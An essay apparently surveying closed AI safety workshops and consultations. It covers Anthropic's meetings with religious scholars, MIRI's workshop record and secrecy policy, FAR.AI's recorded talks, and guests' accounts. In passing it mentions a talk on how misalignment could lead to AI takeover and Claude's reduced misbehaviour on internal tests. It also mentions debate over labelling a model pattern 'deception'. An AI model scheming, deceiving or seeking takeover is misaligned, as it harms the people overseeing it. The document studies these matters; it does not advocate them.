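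Greg Cootsona, who runs a group called AI and Faith, took several pages of notes. In the group's *Near the Room Where it Happens*, he describes a problem that Anthropic's staff brought from an earlier discussion. A Catholic had suggested that Claude remind a despairing user that they are a child of God and can find a way back through repentance. A Buddhist had answered that the trouble is attachment, and that people have no soul. Someone proposed training Claude to combine the two views, and Cootsona wondered how anyone could do that. Staff also showed participants messages in which Claude itself seemed to despair after failing at a task.

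The meeting followed the Chatham House Rule, which is awkward to apply when one group of participants all work for the same company. Cootsona named no Anthropic speaker, but he attributed several remarks to its team, which the Rule, read strictly, forbids. His account would have told readers very little if it had left out which remarks came from Anthropic.

**April 2026.** Some later guests faced tighter restrictions. The Indian Express' *Religious scholars met with Anthropic. What they heard stunned them*, which republishes a New York Times investigation, says that many participants had to sign nondisclosure agreements covering Anthropic's unpublished research. These contracts mainly protect the host, whereas the Chatham House Rule protects anyone who speaks. Despite the agreements, the reporter interviewed 20 thinkers involved in Anthropic's efforts, as well as Olah.

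One of them was Mois Navon, an Orthodox rabbi and former computer engineer who had written a dissertation on the ethics of machine consciousness. After a day of meetings in April, Navon had dinner with Olah and concluded that Anthropic's staff were relating to Claude as a conscious being. Olah told the reporter that he was uncertain whether AI models are conscious.

Donald Sweeting, a former president of Colorado Christian University, attended a two-day summit on moral formation with theologians, ethicists and educators from various traditions. In The Gazette's *Behind the AI curtain at Anthropic*, he says that the hosts began by explaining how AI systems work and what can go wrong with them, and did not ask the guests to endorse anything. Several guests objected strongly when the discussion turned to whether future systems might have some form of consciousness. Sweeting left impressed by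 the staff but unsettled that even careful people did not fully understand what they were building.

Scientific American also describes a late April meeting with Jewish, Hindu, Mormon, Sikh and Greek Orthodox participants as Anthropic widening its circle. Gizmodo lists organisations from the same five traditions at the "Faith-AI Covenant", a New York roundtable that both Anthropic and OpenAI attended. These may well be the same event, in which case Anthropic was a guest.

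### What came out of them

The clearest result is an experiment that Anthropic describes in *Widening the conversation on frontier AI* (2026). At one session, scholars of neuroscience and character formation kept returning to how a mentor can act as an external conscience when someone is under pressure to act against their values. Anthropic's researchers then gave Claude a tool that it could use during a task to receive a short reminder of its ethical commitments. Claude tended to use it just before consequential actions, and often noted its own conflict of interest.

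Claude misbehaved markedly less on several of Anthropic's internal tests when the tool was built into its decision process. Anthropic gave no figures and did not yet know how much of the improvement came from the reminder rather than from stopping to reflect. Testing a version of the tool that returned an irrelevant sentence would help separate the two effects. A discussion with outsiders had still produced a specific, testable idea, which most consultations do not.

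The meetings also produced publicly available criticism. Anthropic asked for feedback on the constitution, and Navon (2026) responded with *Claude's Constitution*, a 35-page critique from the standpoint of Jewish ethics. Navon argues that a list of rules cannot capture morality, so Claude would need to exercise judgement within a framework of values. He also asks whose values those should be.

Many guests told The New York Times that they had arrived sceptical that AI models could have feelings or awareness. Many left willing to take the question seriously, and at least a few were persuaded.

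### Who gains from the consultation

One argument for such meetings is the access they give guests. Anthropic's guests could question the people who study Claude's internal workings and hear about the company's unpublished research, neither of which they could have done by reading the already public constitution.

The company heard objections that its staff were unlikely to hear from each other, and heard them while it could still act on them. Navon told Olah's team that if Claude might be conscious, they had to face what it meant to make it work for people. By Navon's account, they replied that all the laboratories were doing this and that Anthropic was at least being nice to its model. Navon answered, "So you are nice slave owners."

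The main worry is that a host can shape its guests' conclusions without trying to deceive anyone. Participants disagree about whether that happened. Camosy told The Indian Express (*Why Anthropic is turning to religion to shape Claude's values*) that nobody pushed the guests towards a view of Claude's moral status. He was chosen partly for his open-mindedness, and he concluded that current models do not have significant moral status. His conclusion is good evidence that guests were free to disagree. But Navon said discussions about what character would suit Claude's role in society drifted towards what would be good for Claude itself.

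Guests depend on the host for technical facts, which is a bigger problem than pressure. The machine-learning researchers in San Francisco could challenge a speaker's interpretation of an experiment, but most theologians cannot. Some scientists also doubt that Olah's methods can prove what they seem to show. At the Seoul workshop, Atticus Geiger argued that labeling a pattern inside a model "deception" does not show that the pattern does anything. If Anthropic tells guests about signs of "desperation" in Claude, they should also hear that objection, even if Anthropic has a good answer to it. A company could easily address this by inviting an outside interpretability researcher to comment on its evidence.

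The host also chooses what the meeting discusses. The Cosmos Institute essay criticises Anthropic for asking religious traditions what Claude should become without asking as seriously what Claude's users should still be able to do for themselves. The omission is odd, because those traditions have long experience of forming people's judgement. When the essay's author asked Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark whether Claude leaves people better able to think without it, Clark said the company had not measured this. Letting guests set half the agenda would make such omissions less likely.

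A company also gains credit from consulting respected people. Some of the Christian guests in March wondered at first whether Anthropic was looking for political allies, because it was in a public dispute with the Trump administration over military uses of its technology. In May, Olah appeared at the Vatican when Pope Leo XIV presented an encyclical on AI. Mark Coeckelbergh, a philosopher of technology at the University of Vienna, told The Indian Express that some technology leaders deliberately use religious language to attract attention and investment.

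Green rejects the charge of "ethics washing". He thinks religious thinkers would quickly notice insincerity and that the company would struggle to recover from the backlash. All four participants who spoke to The Washington Post believed that Anthropic was sincere. Their testimony is some evidence, but people who accept an invitation and enjoy the conversation are likely to think well of their host. Carissa Véliz, an AI ethicist at Oxford, makes the better objection that companies should be judged by what they do and the incentives their business creates, rather than by their sincerity.

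By that standard, the meetings are weakest in their follow-up. Green said that people at his meeting were keen to listen but unsure what to do with what they had learned. Anthropic has said that it hopes the conversations will inform the constitution, but in its May statement it did not name any passage that had changed because of them. The company could publish the main criticisms from each meeting, including those it rejected, with its response to each. Guests and outsiders would then know whether the advice had mattered.

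## Publishing what was said

Most hosts publish something after a closed workshop, but few publish everything an absent researcher would want. They can disclose that the meeting happened and who came, and they can publish the prepared talks, the results, and the discussion.

Guest lists, talks, results and discussion take different amounts of work to publish and need different permissions. An organiser can announce the guest list in a few minutes, unless guests came on condition of anonymity. Publishing a talk needs only the speaker's agreement, and the speaker has usually prepared it for an audience. Results have to be written up, which can take months. Discussion is the hardest to publish because it may include unplanned remarks from dozens of people. It is also the hardest for absent readers to find elsewhere, because informal arguments, unlike talks, are rarely repeated.

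The table shows what organisers or participants published after eight meetings and, where the date is known, roughly how long after the last day they published it. A dash means nothing of that kind seems to have appeared.

| Meeting | Attendance | Prepared talks | Results | Discussion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI, November 2012 | 4 names | – | Draft paper online, 4 months | Brief account in a post, 4 months |
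| MIRI, December 2013 | 13 names | – | Seven reports online, 1 week | – |
| MIRI, November 2016 | 13 names | – | Topics only | – |
| San Francisco, February 2023 | Total and speakers | Recordings and transcripts online, 7 months | – | Audience questions, in the recordings |
| Stanford, November 2023 | Speakers | Summaries in a report, 8 months | – | Summary in the same report, mostly without names |
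| Berkeley social choice workshop, December 2023 | 27 names | – | Position paper, 4 months | Absorbed into the paper |
| New Orleans, December 2023 | Total and speakers | Online account, 8 weeks; 35 recordings | – | – |
| London, March 2026 | Total and speakers | Online account, 2 weeks; recordings on YouTube | – | – |

### MIRI's missing write-ups

MIRI lists 26 workshops between April 2013 and July 2018. It names or links some kind of write-up for all of the first 12 except the September 2013 workshop. For the other 14, it links nothing and usually gives only the topics.

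| Year | Workshops | With a write-up named or linked |
|---|---|---|
| 2013 | 5 | 4 |
| 2014 | 1 | 1 |
| 2015 | 6 | 6 |
| 2016 | 10 | 0 |
| 2017 | 3 | 0 |
| 2018 | 1 | 0 |

The redesigned version of MIRI's list omits one workshop from August 2016 but gives the same total because it includes the April 2016 workshop twice.

This count uses a loose standard for the early years. It includes July 2013 partly because Demski briefly discussed the main result in a blog post, and the write-ups for all six 2015 workshops are posts about projects that participants began there. If only papers and technical reports counted, the last workshop included would be the one in May 2014.

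A missing link doesn't prove that a workshop produced nothing, however. *Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent Papers from MIRI's Agent Foundations Research Agenda* (2016), compiled by the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, covers a paper by Benya Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar on how a formal logical system can reason about itself. They published it at a conference in August 2015, 21 months after both attended MIRI's Oxford workshop. MIRI does not mention the paper in its entry for that workshop. The two may have started working together there, but the only evidence is that both attended and later wrote the paper together.

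Similarly, Evan Hubinger, who attended the July 2018 workshop, was a co-author of "The Inner Alignment Problem", which MIRI described as forthcoming. So at least some people who attended the later workshops were still writing for the public, though this may have had nothing to do with the workshops.

### Research that stays private by default

An obvious explanation for the missing links is that MIRI stopped publishing on purpose. In MIRI's *2018 update* (22 November 2018), Nate Soares announced that most of its research would be "nondisclosed-by-default", meaning that results would stay inside MIRI unless someone explicitly decided to release them, usually because they expected a specific benefit for safety. MIRI's *2018 in review* (2019) confirms that the policy applied to its research overall.

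Soares worried that understanding how to align AI might also help people make it more capable. He compared two pieces of mathematics. Interval arithmetic tracks the smallest and largest values a calculation could have after rounding errors. It makes the answer more trustworthy but the calculation no faster, so publishing something like it would be safe. Probability theory was central to the discovery of machine-learning methods that can recognise cats, though the theory alone doesn't tell anyone how to write such a program. Soares could not tell whether MIRI's work would be more like interval arithmetic or probability theory, and thought it might take years to find out.

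He thought the danger was smaller if AGI was close, because existing deep-learning methods would then probably lead to it before MIRI's theory could influence anyone. But MIRI's researchers disagreed about timing, and he did not want a policy that was safe only if AGI came soon. Deep learning has driven most AI progress since 2018, so publication was probably less dangerous than he feared, though he could not have known that then.

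Soares also thought secrecy helped people think, because some researchers, himself included, had been flinching away from ideas whose consequences they had not yet worked through. MIRI tried "closed" retreats and rooms, where everyone knew that no idea would leave without a long approval process, and researchers reported thinking more freely and brainstorming more widely. This is some of the most direct testimony about how secrecy affects alignment research, but MIRI gave no numbers, and people who already worry about leaking dangerous ideas are the most likely to feel relieved when they no longer have to.

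Soares also argued that early work is not worth the effort of explaining. Michael Faraday recorded his discoveries about electromagnetism in hundreds of pages of notes, which James Clerk Maxwell later condensed into a few equations. Soares thought most scientists could skip the notes and wait for the equations. The weakness of the comparison is that Maxwell reached his equations by reading Faraday, and would have had to start without the notes if Faraday had kept them private.

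Soares acknowledged substantial drawbacks. MIRI would find it harder to attract and assess recruits, get less feedback from visitors and outside researchers, and have less to show donors. Others working on the same problems would also learn of useful ideas later. Most of these drawbacks apply to workshops with outside guests, since MIRI had used its workshops to find recruits and collaborators.

The policy cannot by itself explain the gap in the list, because all 14 workshops without a linked write-up had finished before the announcement. The last workshop with a linked write-up was in August 2015, and the first of the 14 without one was in April 2016, more than two and a half years before the announcement. The research that MIRI most wanted to protect was also fairly new. MIRI said in its 2017 fundraising post that it was starting to explore new research directions, although Soares traced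 a predecessor of that work to about 2015.

MIRI may have kept some research private before it had a general policy of doing so, since Soares wrote only that the drawbacks had stopped it from adopting the policy "for most of our research" years earlier. But secrecy is an unlikely reason for omitting links from every workshop, including one in March 2017 for people who had hardly worked with MIRI. MIRI would also have been less willing to publish the topics if it had been trying to hide its work.

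Shorter meetings don't fully explain this either. None of the 14 lasted more than three days, but neither did the 2015 workshops, which all led to posts. The most likely explanation is that MIRI stopped keeping track of what came out of its workshops, perhaps because explaining its work had become less of a priority. Soares admitted as much about his own writing. He had solved the original version of one of MIRI's central problems, which concerned AI systems that build successors, and promised a paper "soon. Or, at least, eventually."

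### Recordings from the large meetings

Organisers of the large meetings have published talks much more consistently. On 28 September 2023, seven months after the San Francisco workshop ended, Ngo announced that its organisers had released recordings and transcripts of the talks. OpenAI had released GPT-4 two weeks after the workshop, so the models discussed in the talks were no longer the latest by the time outsiders could hear them.

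The transcripts include remarks that a paper would leave out. In *Opening Remarks*, Sutskever told the 80 guests that the intention was to expose mainstream machine-learning researchers to ideas in alignment. In *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*, Christiano (2023) warned listeners that his talk was "a little bit on the crazier end" and invited them to object as he went along, so readers can tell that he was offering an argument for debate rather than an established result.

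The recorded questions and interruptions from the audience show which claims other experts disputed. Publishing them requires more care than publishing a talk, because a speaker has agreed to be filmed, while an audience member who interrupts may have forgotten the camera is there. Ngo did not say how the organisers obtained the audience's consent.

The *San Francisco Alignment Workshop* page seems to include every talk. It has nine recordings, one for each of the seven main talks and one for each day's lightning talks. Leike's talk has a different title there than in Ngo's announcement, so it can look like a session is missing. The transcripts may be less complete. A 2025 copy of *Lightning Talks (Day 2)* (2023), which covers ten talks, has a transcript heading with nothing below it.

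New Orleans has a larger gap. *NOLA Alignment Workshop 2023* counts 38 talks, but FAR.AI lists only 35 recordings under *New Orleans Alignment Workshop*, and the opening remarks by Ngo and Tim Lillicrap are not among them. If FAR.AI counted those remarks as two of the 38 talks, one other talk is missing; otherwise, three are. There may be an ordinary reason, such as speakers declining to be on video or a recording failing. But FAR.AI refers visitors to the "full recordings", so they have no reason to suspect that any are missing.

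FAR.AI has become faster at publishing written accounts. Its account of the New Orleans meeting took eight weeks to appear, while *San Diego Alignment Workshop 2025* (2025) and *London Alignment Workshop 2026* each appeared 14 days after the meeting. The London account lists 34 talks with their speakers and describes most in a sentence or two. FAR.AI also put recordings on YouTube but reported nothing from the private conversations, in keeping with its off-the-record rule.

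Posting talks and keeping conversations private is sensible, and it gives outsiders a lot for little extra work. It also makes the record lopsided. Someone who knows the London workshop only from FAR.AI's account will know what 34 people argued, but not which arguments persuaded the other guests or which ones were refuted in informal conversation.

### Discussion without names

Organisers can publish some of that discussion without exposing the people who took part. *Workshop on Sociotechnical AI Safety* (Valenzuela and Harding, 2024) reports on a two-day meeting at Stanford in November 2023 that brought together AI safety researchers and people who study fairness, accountability, transparency and ethics in AI. The report names the speakers when it summarises their talks, but attributes most of the discussion to "the audience" or "participants".

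A talk by Dylan Hadfield-Menell of MIT shows how well this can work. It presented a mathematical result about an optimiser, a system that pushes some measure as high as it can, when the measure covers only some of the things a person cares about. Under mild assumptions, the person eventually ends up arbitrarily badly off, because the optimiser sacrifices what the measure omits to gain more of what it includes. Hadfield-Menell then reinterpreted the omitted things as omitted people. On this reading, people whom an AI system's designers ignore end up worse off than before, rather than merely missing its benefits.

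Audience members replied that the proof treats the things people care about as independent. If improving one also improves another, the conclusion might not follow. Readers can assess that objection without knowing who made it.

Knowing who raised an objection matters more when it concerns someone's interests. Researchers from Google DeepMind described a study in which focus groups from marginalised communities in the United States discussed how a model should behave, and the discussions were turned into rules by researchers. Participants questioned how much legitimacy such an exercise could have when a leading AI developer ran it. It would help to know whether a rival company's employee or an advocate for one of those communities raised that objection. A summary could use a broad description, such as "an academic", as long as enough academics attended that it wouldn't identify the speaker.

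The Stanford report took about eight months, far longer than FAR.AI's accounts. It is also much more detailed, and summarising an argument fairly takes longer than listing talks. An organiser who can't spare the time could poll the guests instead, as CEA did for its 2026 summit, although a poll records opinions without the reasons for them.

### From a workshop to a paper

Participants can also turn their discussion into a paper. According to its website, the workshop *Social Choice for AI Ethics and Safety 2023* (SC4AI'23) had 27 participants, including its organisers, Vincent Conitzer, Jobst Heitzig and Wesley Holliday. It took place at UC Berkeley on 6–8 December 2023. Social choice theory is the study of how to combine many people's preferences or judgements into one decision, as in an election.

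Open Philanthropy's *University of California Berkeley AI Alignment Workshop* describes a $26,000 gift for this small meeting of specialists in social choice and alignment. Part of the money paid for Heitzig to attend three machine-learning conferences. CHAI and two other bodies gave further support, so the workshop's total cost may have exceeded $26,000.

Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024) write in the acknowledgements of *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* that the paper "grew out of" the workshop, and they thank Open Philanthropy for making the meeting possible. Nine of the 12 authors, including all three organisers, are on the workshop's list of participants. The three not listed are Bob Jacobs, Stuart Russell and Emanuel Tewolde.

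The authors worked quickly. Conitzer (2024) was already preparing a talk that drew on the workshop the month after it took place. Several of the paper's references cite web pages accessed on 31 January 2024, less than eight weeks after the meeting. The paper appeared in April and then in that year's ICML proceedings.

The paper by Conitzer and colleagues is about a practical problem in reinforcement learning from human feedback. People disagree about which of a model's answers is best, so a company that trains on their judgements needs a method for combining them. The paper shows how much the choice of method matters with an example in which 23 voters rank three options, which could be three answers from a chatbot.

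| Voters | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | A | B | C |
| 4 | A | C | B |
| 9 | B | C | A |
| 4 | C | A | B |
| 2 | C | B | A |

- The Borda count gives an option two points for each first place and one for each second place. C wins with 25 points, against 24 for B and 20 for A.
- Instant runoff removes the option with the fewest first places, which is C with six. Four of those voters then go to A and two to B, so A wins by 12 to 11.
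- Ranked pairs compares the options two at a time. A beats B by 12 to 11, B beats C by 13 to 10, and C beats A by 15 to 8, so the majorities go round in a circle. The method drops the narrowest of these victories, A over B, which leaves B as the winner.

Each option wins under one of the three methods, even though everyone's preferences stay the same. A company that trains a model on many people's preferences is therefore using some voting method, whether or not it chose one deliberately. The paper argues that the company should choose its method by drawing on a field in which researchers have studied the consequences since the 1950s. It also raises the questions of who should give the feedback, in what form, and whether groups that disagree strongly should have separate AI systems.

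This was a good subject for a three-day workshop. The theory already existed, and a position paper, unlike most of MIRI's write-ups, can present an argument and open questions without proving a new theorem. But the paper says little about who contributed what. It thanks the other 18 participants as a group, so any of them who supplied an important idea got no individual credit.

Research on the subject has continued to grow. *Social Choice for AI Ethics and Safety 2025* (SC4AI'25) records a second workshop at a conference in Detroit in May 2025, with Eric Pacuit, a co-author of the 2024 paper, joining the organisers. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) surveys the research, including proofs that some alignment methods lack properties that people want from a fair voting rule. Not all of this work came from the Berkeley workshop, since the 2024 paper cites researchers who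 were already applying social choice to human feedback.

### A procedure for organisers

An organiser can prevent most of these problems by making a few decisions before anyone arrives.

1. Ask for consent to record when confirming each speaker. Treat the video, the transcript and the audience's questions as separate permissions, and set a date by which speakers can withdraw a talk. Tell the audience which sessions have a camera, and let people submit questions in writing if they don't want to appear.
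2. Put writing time in the schedule, as MIRI did in December 2013. At a five-day research workshop this might be most of the last day, with no new problems after lunch on the fourth. It also helps to have a guest who enjoys explaining things. MIRI's *7 new technical reports and a new paper* (2013) directed readers to two blog posts about the workshop by John Baez.
3. Name one author for each result before people leave, and agree on a date for a first draft. If someone thinks a result might be dangerous, name the person who will decide whether to release it and set a date for that decision too. Otherwise a short pause can turn into years of silence without anyone having chosen it.
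4. Give one person the job of writing a summary of the discussion without names. It should record the main claims, the objections to them and the questions nobody could answer. Send it to all participants and give them a week to ask for changes. The writer should also disguise any remark whose subject would give the speaker away, such as one about an obscure voting rule at a meeting like Berkeley's.
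5. Publish a list of every talk and result, including the ones that are not available, and mark each as published, in preparation, withheld or abandoned. Put a date in the calendar, perhaps a year later, to update it.

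## Attending as an outside academic

A mathematician or physicist can learn from recordings and reports what people discussed at a closed workshop, but earlier guests can better judge whether the next one is worth a week. The most useful accounts are those that guests wrote on their own initiative, since organisers choose the testimonials on their websites to promote their events. Independent accounts are biased too, because guests who were mildly disappointed seldom write about the meeting.

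Three accounts of these events come from outside academics, people with a post or training in another field. John Baez attended a research workshop in 2013, a logician called Arthur attended an introductory retreat in 2019, and Kyungeun Lim attended a large meeting in 2026.

### John Baez at MIRI's December 2013 workshop

Baez was a professor of mathematics at the University of California, Riverside, and already well known for explaining advanced mathematics and physics online. He knew MIRI's ideas before he went. He had interviewed Yudkowsky, who argued that Baez should not spend his effort on environmental problems. A commenter on *John Baez Interviews with Eliezer (Parts 2 and 3)* found the argument extremely convincing, but noted that Baez had replied "Ably argued!" and presumably gone back to his usual pursuits. Baez also used Google+ to discuss the draft paper from MIRI's first workshop,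 and Yudkowsky directed readers of *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic* to that discussion.

Baez wrote two blog posts about the December workshop. One introduced its two themes, Löb's theorem and how a reasoner might learn mathematical truths from examples, as a scientist does. In *Results from MIRI's December workshop*, Fallenstein suggested reading this post before the technical reports. The post also reached at least one person outside MIRI's usual audience, a blogger who had long admired Baez's column on mathematical physics. That blogger's *Logic, Probability, Reflection, and more* (2014) passed on the workshop's themes to other readers.

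However, Baez wrote none of the seven technical reports. An interview two months later, *John Baez on Research Tactics*, suggests a reason. Luke Muehlhauser, then MIRI's executive director, asked him how he chooses what to work on. Baez said that he keeps long lists of questions and thinks about them on and off for years. He starts intense work on one only when he thinks it is important and can see how to solve it. He also likes to write about unfamiliar subjects so that experts will correct him or tell him more. A week in Berkeley gave him a new subject to write about, but little time to find a problem he could see how to solve.

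Almost 11 years later, Cunningham (2024) returned to the subject, telling an online forum of category theorists about a way to use symmetry to assign probabilities to logical statements. For example, take four elements w, x, y and z of an unknown set. There are 15 possible patterns of equality among them. In three of these, w and x are the same while y and z are different, so the method gives that statement a probability of 3/15, or 1/5.

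Baez recalled that participants in MIRI's meeting on the same question had not arrived at specific formulas like these. He advised Cunningham to cite MIRI's papers in any publication, and hoped Cunningham could check that the probabilities were coherent, which MIRI's group had also required. But he called MIRI's researchers "the AI crowd", spoke of the papers as theirs, and seems not to have taken the research further himself. That might disappoint an organiser hoping for a collaborator, though MIRI did get a clear public explanation from someone mathematicians already read.

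### A job candidate at the 2019 retreat

Arthur had been a postdoctoral researcher in logic and automata theory, the study of abstract computing machines. He describes his visit in *AIRCS Workshop*, named after the AI Risk for Computer Scientists retreats that MIRI and CFAR ran together. He went because he had applied to work at MIRI after its recruiter, Buck Shlegeris, encouraged software engineers to apply.

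The application began with a quiz and two one-hour calls. Arthur told his interviewer that he was not convinced MIRI's work was important, and that MIRI had a strong incentive to be persuasive because it raised money by convincing people its work mattered. MIRI still invited him to the retreat. It also gave him a 14-hour programming task, which paid him more in two hours than a PhD student in France earned in a day.

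He had four goals: to learn what people could do to advance AI safety, to understand why others thought the risk was so high, to get an internship at MIRI, and to enjoy California and meet a community he had read about. Afterwards he called the trip to California mostly a success and his understanding of the risk "kind of a success". He considered his attempts to learn what people could do and to get the internship complete failures.

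About 20 guests spent four days together, mostly in 70-minute sessions. The organisers split them into small groups and repeated the sessions so everyone could talk with the teachers. Arthur enjoyed the technical conversations between sessions, which covered programming languages and mathematics and often had nothing to do with AI.

The sessions were less technical than Arthur had expected. Many taught general reasoning techniques, which guests practised on a problem of their own. There were also "circles", in which members of a group try to say what they are feeling and thinking at that moment. After two circles in small groups and a long one with everybody, another guest asked why they were doing this when they had only four days and were supposed to be talking about AI. Arthur decided to trust the organisers, but could not tell what would count as doing the exercise correctly.

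In one session on AI, Shlegeris compared the computing power of all the brains on Earth with that of computers. By this calculation, a supercomputer should already be able to simulate a person, and a future one could simulate all of evolution. He then asked the guests what was wrong with the argument. Arthur replied that such a simulation would also need the creatures' environments and their interactions. His main objection was that software doesn't work by default, and having a fast enough machine doesn't mean anyone knows how to write the program. The argument reminded him of students who asked why their programs had failed when he could not see why they had expected them to work.

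Nobody explained in the sessions why the organisers considered the risk so high, so he asked them individually. He was willing to accept that even a 2% chance of everyone dying in the next century would justify a hundred research careers, but he wanted to know why the chance was at least 2%. One person thought AGI was fewer than ten breakthroughs away, and another pointed to the speed of progress. He also heard that if AI research stalled, people could still reach AGI by simulating a brain.

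None of this convinced Arthur, but he found out where he and the staff disagreed. He had just learned a CFAR technique called double crux, in which two people look for a question whose answer would change both their minds. He expected the remaining breakthroughs to take decades of basic research, doubted that companies would pay for it, and thought universities were under too much pressure to publish quickly. He concluded that he was far more pessimistic than most of the staff about the future of research in general. AI has advanced quickly since then, so his pessimism looks mistaken, but the result was useful for someone who came to understand a disagreement.

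### Mixing a workshop with a job interview

Looking for work made the retreat harder for Arthur. The organisers asked guests to practise on a personal problem, and his main one was that he had no salary. The person helping him with it might later advise MIRI on whether to hire him. The retreat was also partly a job interview for him, and he had to fill in a feedback form about it before he knew the result.

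A member of MIRI's staff told Arthur to think of the retreat as a place to socialise and perhaps make contacts, not as an interview. Arthur accepted that nobody was taking notes on him, but still thought it was an interview because it could affect the decision. About half a week after the retreat, Shlegeris told him that MIRI did not want to go further with him for now.

Shlegeris replied publicly to the post after Arthur had reviewed a draft. He called Arthur a really smart person and a good programmer, and said Arthur had done well on the programming task, as he had expected. But he thought Arthur had misinterpreted several people's remarks, and said that "being asked to be as honest as possible" was a poor description of circling.

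Shlegeris confirmed that the retreat had determined whether MIRI would make an offer then. His best guess beforehand had been that Arthur knew too little about AI safety to be a good fit immediately, but inviting him seemed worth the risk. Shlegeris thought he normally warned candidates that the combination would be awkward, and he wished he knew how to handle it better. Arthur said he might have forgotten the warning, but he would have liked to know Shlegeris's initial guess.

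Anna Salamon, who helped run the retreats, stressed that recruiting for MIRI was only part of their purpose. Some guests went straight to MIRI, some came back several times while learning about the field, some went to work on safety elsewhere, and others decided the subject was not for them. She considered all of these good outcomes.

Salamon also disputed Arthur's report that she had given guests a rule against discussing AI safety with anyone who had not asked to hear about it. She said that neither she nor the retreat had such a rule, although she usually followed that practice herself. Arthur thought the organisers' caution explained why the programme had no lecture on how soon dangerous AI might arrive. He said that when he asked about this, a MIRI researcher replied that they did not want to be the one to tell everyone they were going to die. Salamon said she does try to answer people's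 questions, while letting them take in the subject at their own pace.

One guest denied holding the view about simulating a worm's brain that Arthur had attributed to him, and Arthur admitted he was alarmed by how much he had misremembered. Edward Kmett, a well-known functional programmer who worked with MIRI, had attended eight to ten of the retreats, partly to learn how to talk about the subject with computer scientists. He told Arthur that an expert on logic and automata theory was exactly what he had needed at the time. Arthur had not realised he was helping Kmett, and he did not get the internship.

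One commenter thought the problem had affected Arthur more than it would most guests. That may be true, since someone with a secure job has less to lose. But Arthur describes three occasions on which he held something back:

- He kept his real objection to the talk on computing power to himself, partly because it would probably not have helped his application.
- He wanted to ask what MIRI would have him do if it hired him, and did not.
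- He told Shlegeris that he was not asking for an early rejection, although he would have preferred to know.

No confidentiality rule could have helped, because the person whose opinion worried him was in the room. An organiser could reduce the problem by choosing staff for the personal exercises who have no say in hiring, and by telling candidates who does. Inviting candidates only after the hiring decision would remove the problem, but the organiser would lose the chance to see how they think over several days. An organiser can fairly ask candidates to attend while still being assessed if they know this before they travel.

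### A physicist at FAR.AI's London workshop

Before her fellowship, Lim did physics research and worked with machine learning in industry. She came to London in March 2026 with a specific project on measuring whether machine unlearning works. Unlearning methods try to remove dangerous knowledge from a trained model. A model that has lost the knowledge can give the same answers as one that still has it but doesn't reveal it, so she wanted a test based on the model's internal structure.

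Other guests started inviting her to one-on-ones before the meeting began, and she had three or four scheduled each day. She also talked with people over meals and coffee, and joined other people's one-on-ones when the subjects overlapped. Explaining the project so many times made her description of it clearer.

Lim's project was also why she asked so many guests about activations and weights. Activations depend on what someone has just typed into the model, so they might distort a test of what the model knows. Some researchers asked her in reply what exactly she was trying to find out. She found that question more useful than any direct answer, because she had been choosing a method before deciding what her measure needed to do.

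Two people independently told her to talk to the same researcher, whose work was close to hers. He had thought about the problem for longer than she had, and gave her feedback as if he were reviewing a paper. A journal reviewer might have made the same points, but only after she had done months of work that she could now avoid.

Over coffee, another researcher shared a paper she was working on and suggested that Lim contact her after the fellowship about possibly collaborating. Lim wrote her account the same month, too early to know whether a collaboration would follow. She acknowledges that she was new to the field and had attended only one such workshop. She was pleased to receive a friendly public comment from FAR.AI, which is a reason to read her praise of the organisation with some care and to treat the specific advice she describes as better evidence than her overall impression.

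Most of the shorter talks lasted about ten minutes, and hearing so many in a row taught her the field's vocabulary quickly. A discussion group on interpretability then let her explore the area closest to her project in more depth. She also realised that large language models differed from the models she knew in kind as well as in size, because even designing a controlled experiment on them is hard.

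### Why the visits turned out differently

Lim and Arthur both met friendly people and asked them direct questions, but Lim had a project for them to criticise, while Arthur had a general question about the risk and a private one about his job. Baez didn't need a project or a question, because he already had an audience and was good at explaining things. Three people are too few to prove a pattern, and the meetings differed, but strangers probably find it easier to help a guest who brings something concrete.

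The host can also supply the concrete problem. *My Trip to the Alignment Research Center* (2025) is a statistical physicist's account of two weeks at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), the Berkeley organisation that Christiano founded in 2021. Mike Winer, a physicist affiliated with ARC, suggested the visit after meeting the visitor at a workshop on AI and physics. Although this was a research visit rather than a workshop, it gave the visitor the clear connection between the danger and the daily work that Arthur had wanted.

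ARC's researchers want to understand a model's workings well enough to estimate its behaviour at least as accurately as they could by testing it on many inputs. The physicist explains why testing alone is not enough. Tests might show that a model does something catastrophic on fewer than one input in a million, but that is still far too often for a system that billions of people use for years, and nobody can run enough tests to establish a rate of one in 10^30.

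Understanding a model might help researchers show that a catastrophe is very unlikely. If a catastrophe requires three independent conditions, each with a probability below 10^−10, the probability of all three together is below 10^−30. If the conditions are not independent and tend to occur together, the probability could be nearly as high as 10^−10. Still, a newcomer can see from this example what a researcher would have to prove and why it would help.

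ARC gave the visitor small problems that suited a statistical physicist, and the work was mostly arguing about combinatorics at a whiteboard. ARC has a clear hiring process, in which candidates usually spend ten weeks as visiting researchers before either side commits to a full-time job. The post encourages readers to apply, so it is partly an advertisement. Its author had been curious about ARC for years and was easier to please than a sceptic.

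A student at Carnegie Mellon University had a more mixed experience at a weekend retreat that student groups from MIT and Harvard ran in March 2026. In *Are we cooked?* (2026), the student describes arriving critical of AI companies and planning an academic career. Speakers came from Anthropic, Redwood Research and other organisations, but only one speaker on the busiest day came from academia. Many people there expected AI to automate research within a few years and questioned whether someone starting a PhD could have enough impact.

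The student left more sympathetic to people who work at AI companies, and less sure about waiting to make a difference through academia. These may have been sensible responses to good arguments, but the student heard those arguments during a weekend of nearly constant conversation among people who mostly shared the same assumptions. On one day the conversation lasted from 10 in the morning until 5 the next morning. Afterwards the student fell ill and felt alone for several days, and learned that other workshop attendees feel the same way. Anyone considering a career change after such a retreat would do well to wait a few weeks and talk to someone who did not attend.

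### What guests gained and what they missed

The accounts agree most on the value of quick correction. Lim learned within two days that she needed a clearer research question, and Arthur found the source of his disagreement with MIRI's staff in one conversation. Guests can also see work before it is public. In Open Philanthropy's *10 27 2013 conversation about MIRI strategy* (2013), a speaker from MIRI describes starting a reading group, with some workshop participants, on the nearly complete draft of Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*. MIRI wanted the people working on its technical problems to also think about strategy.

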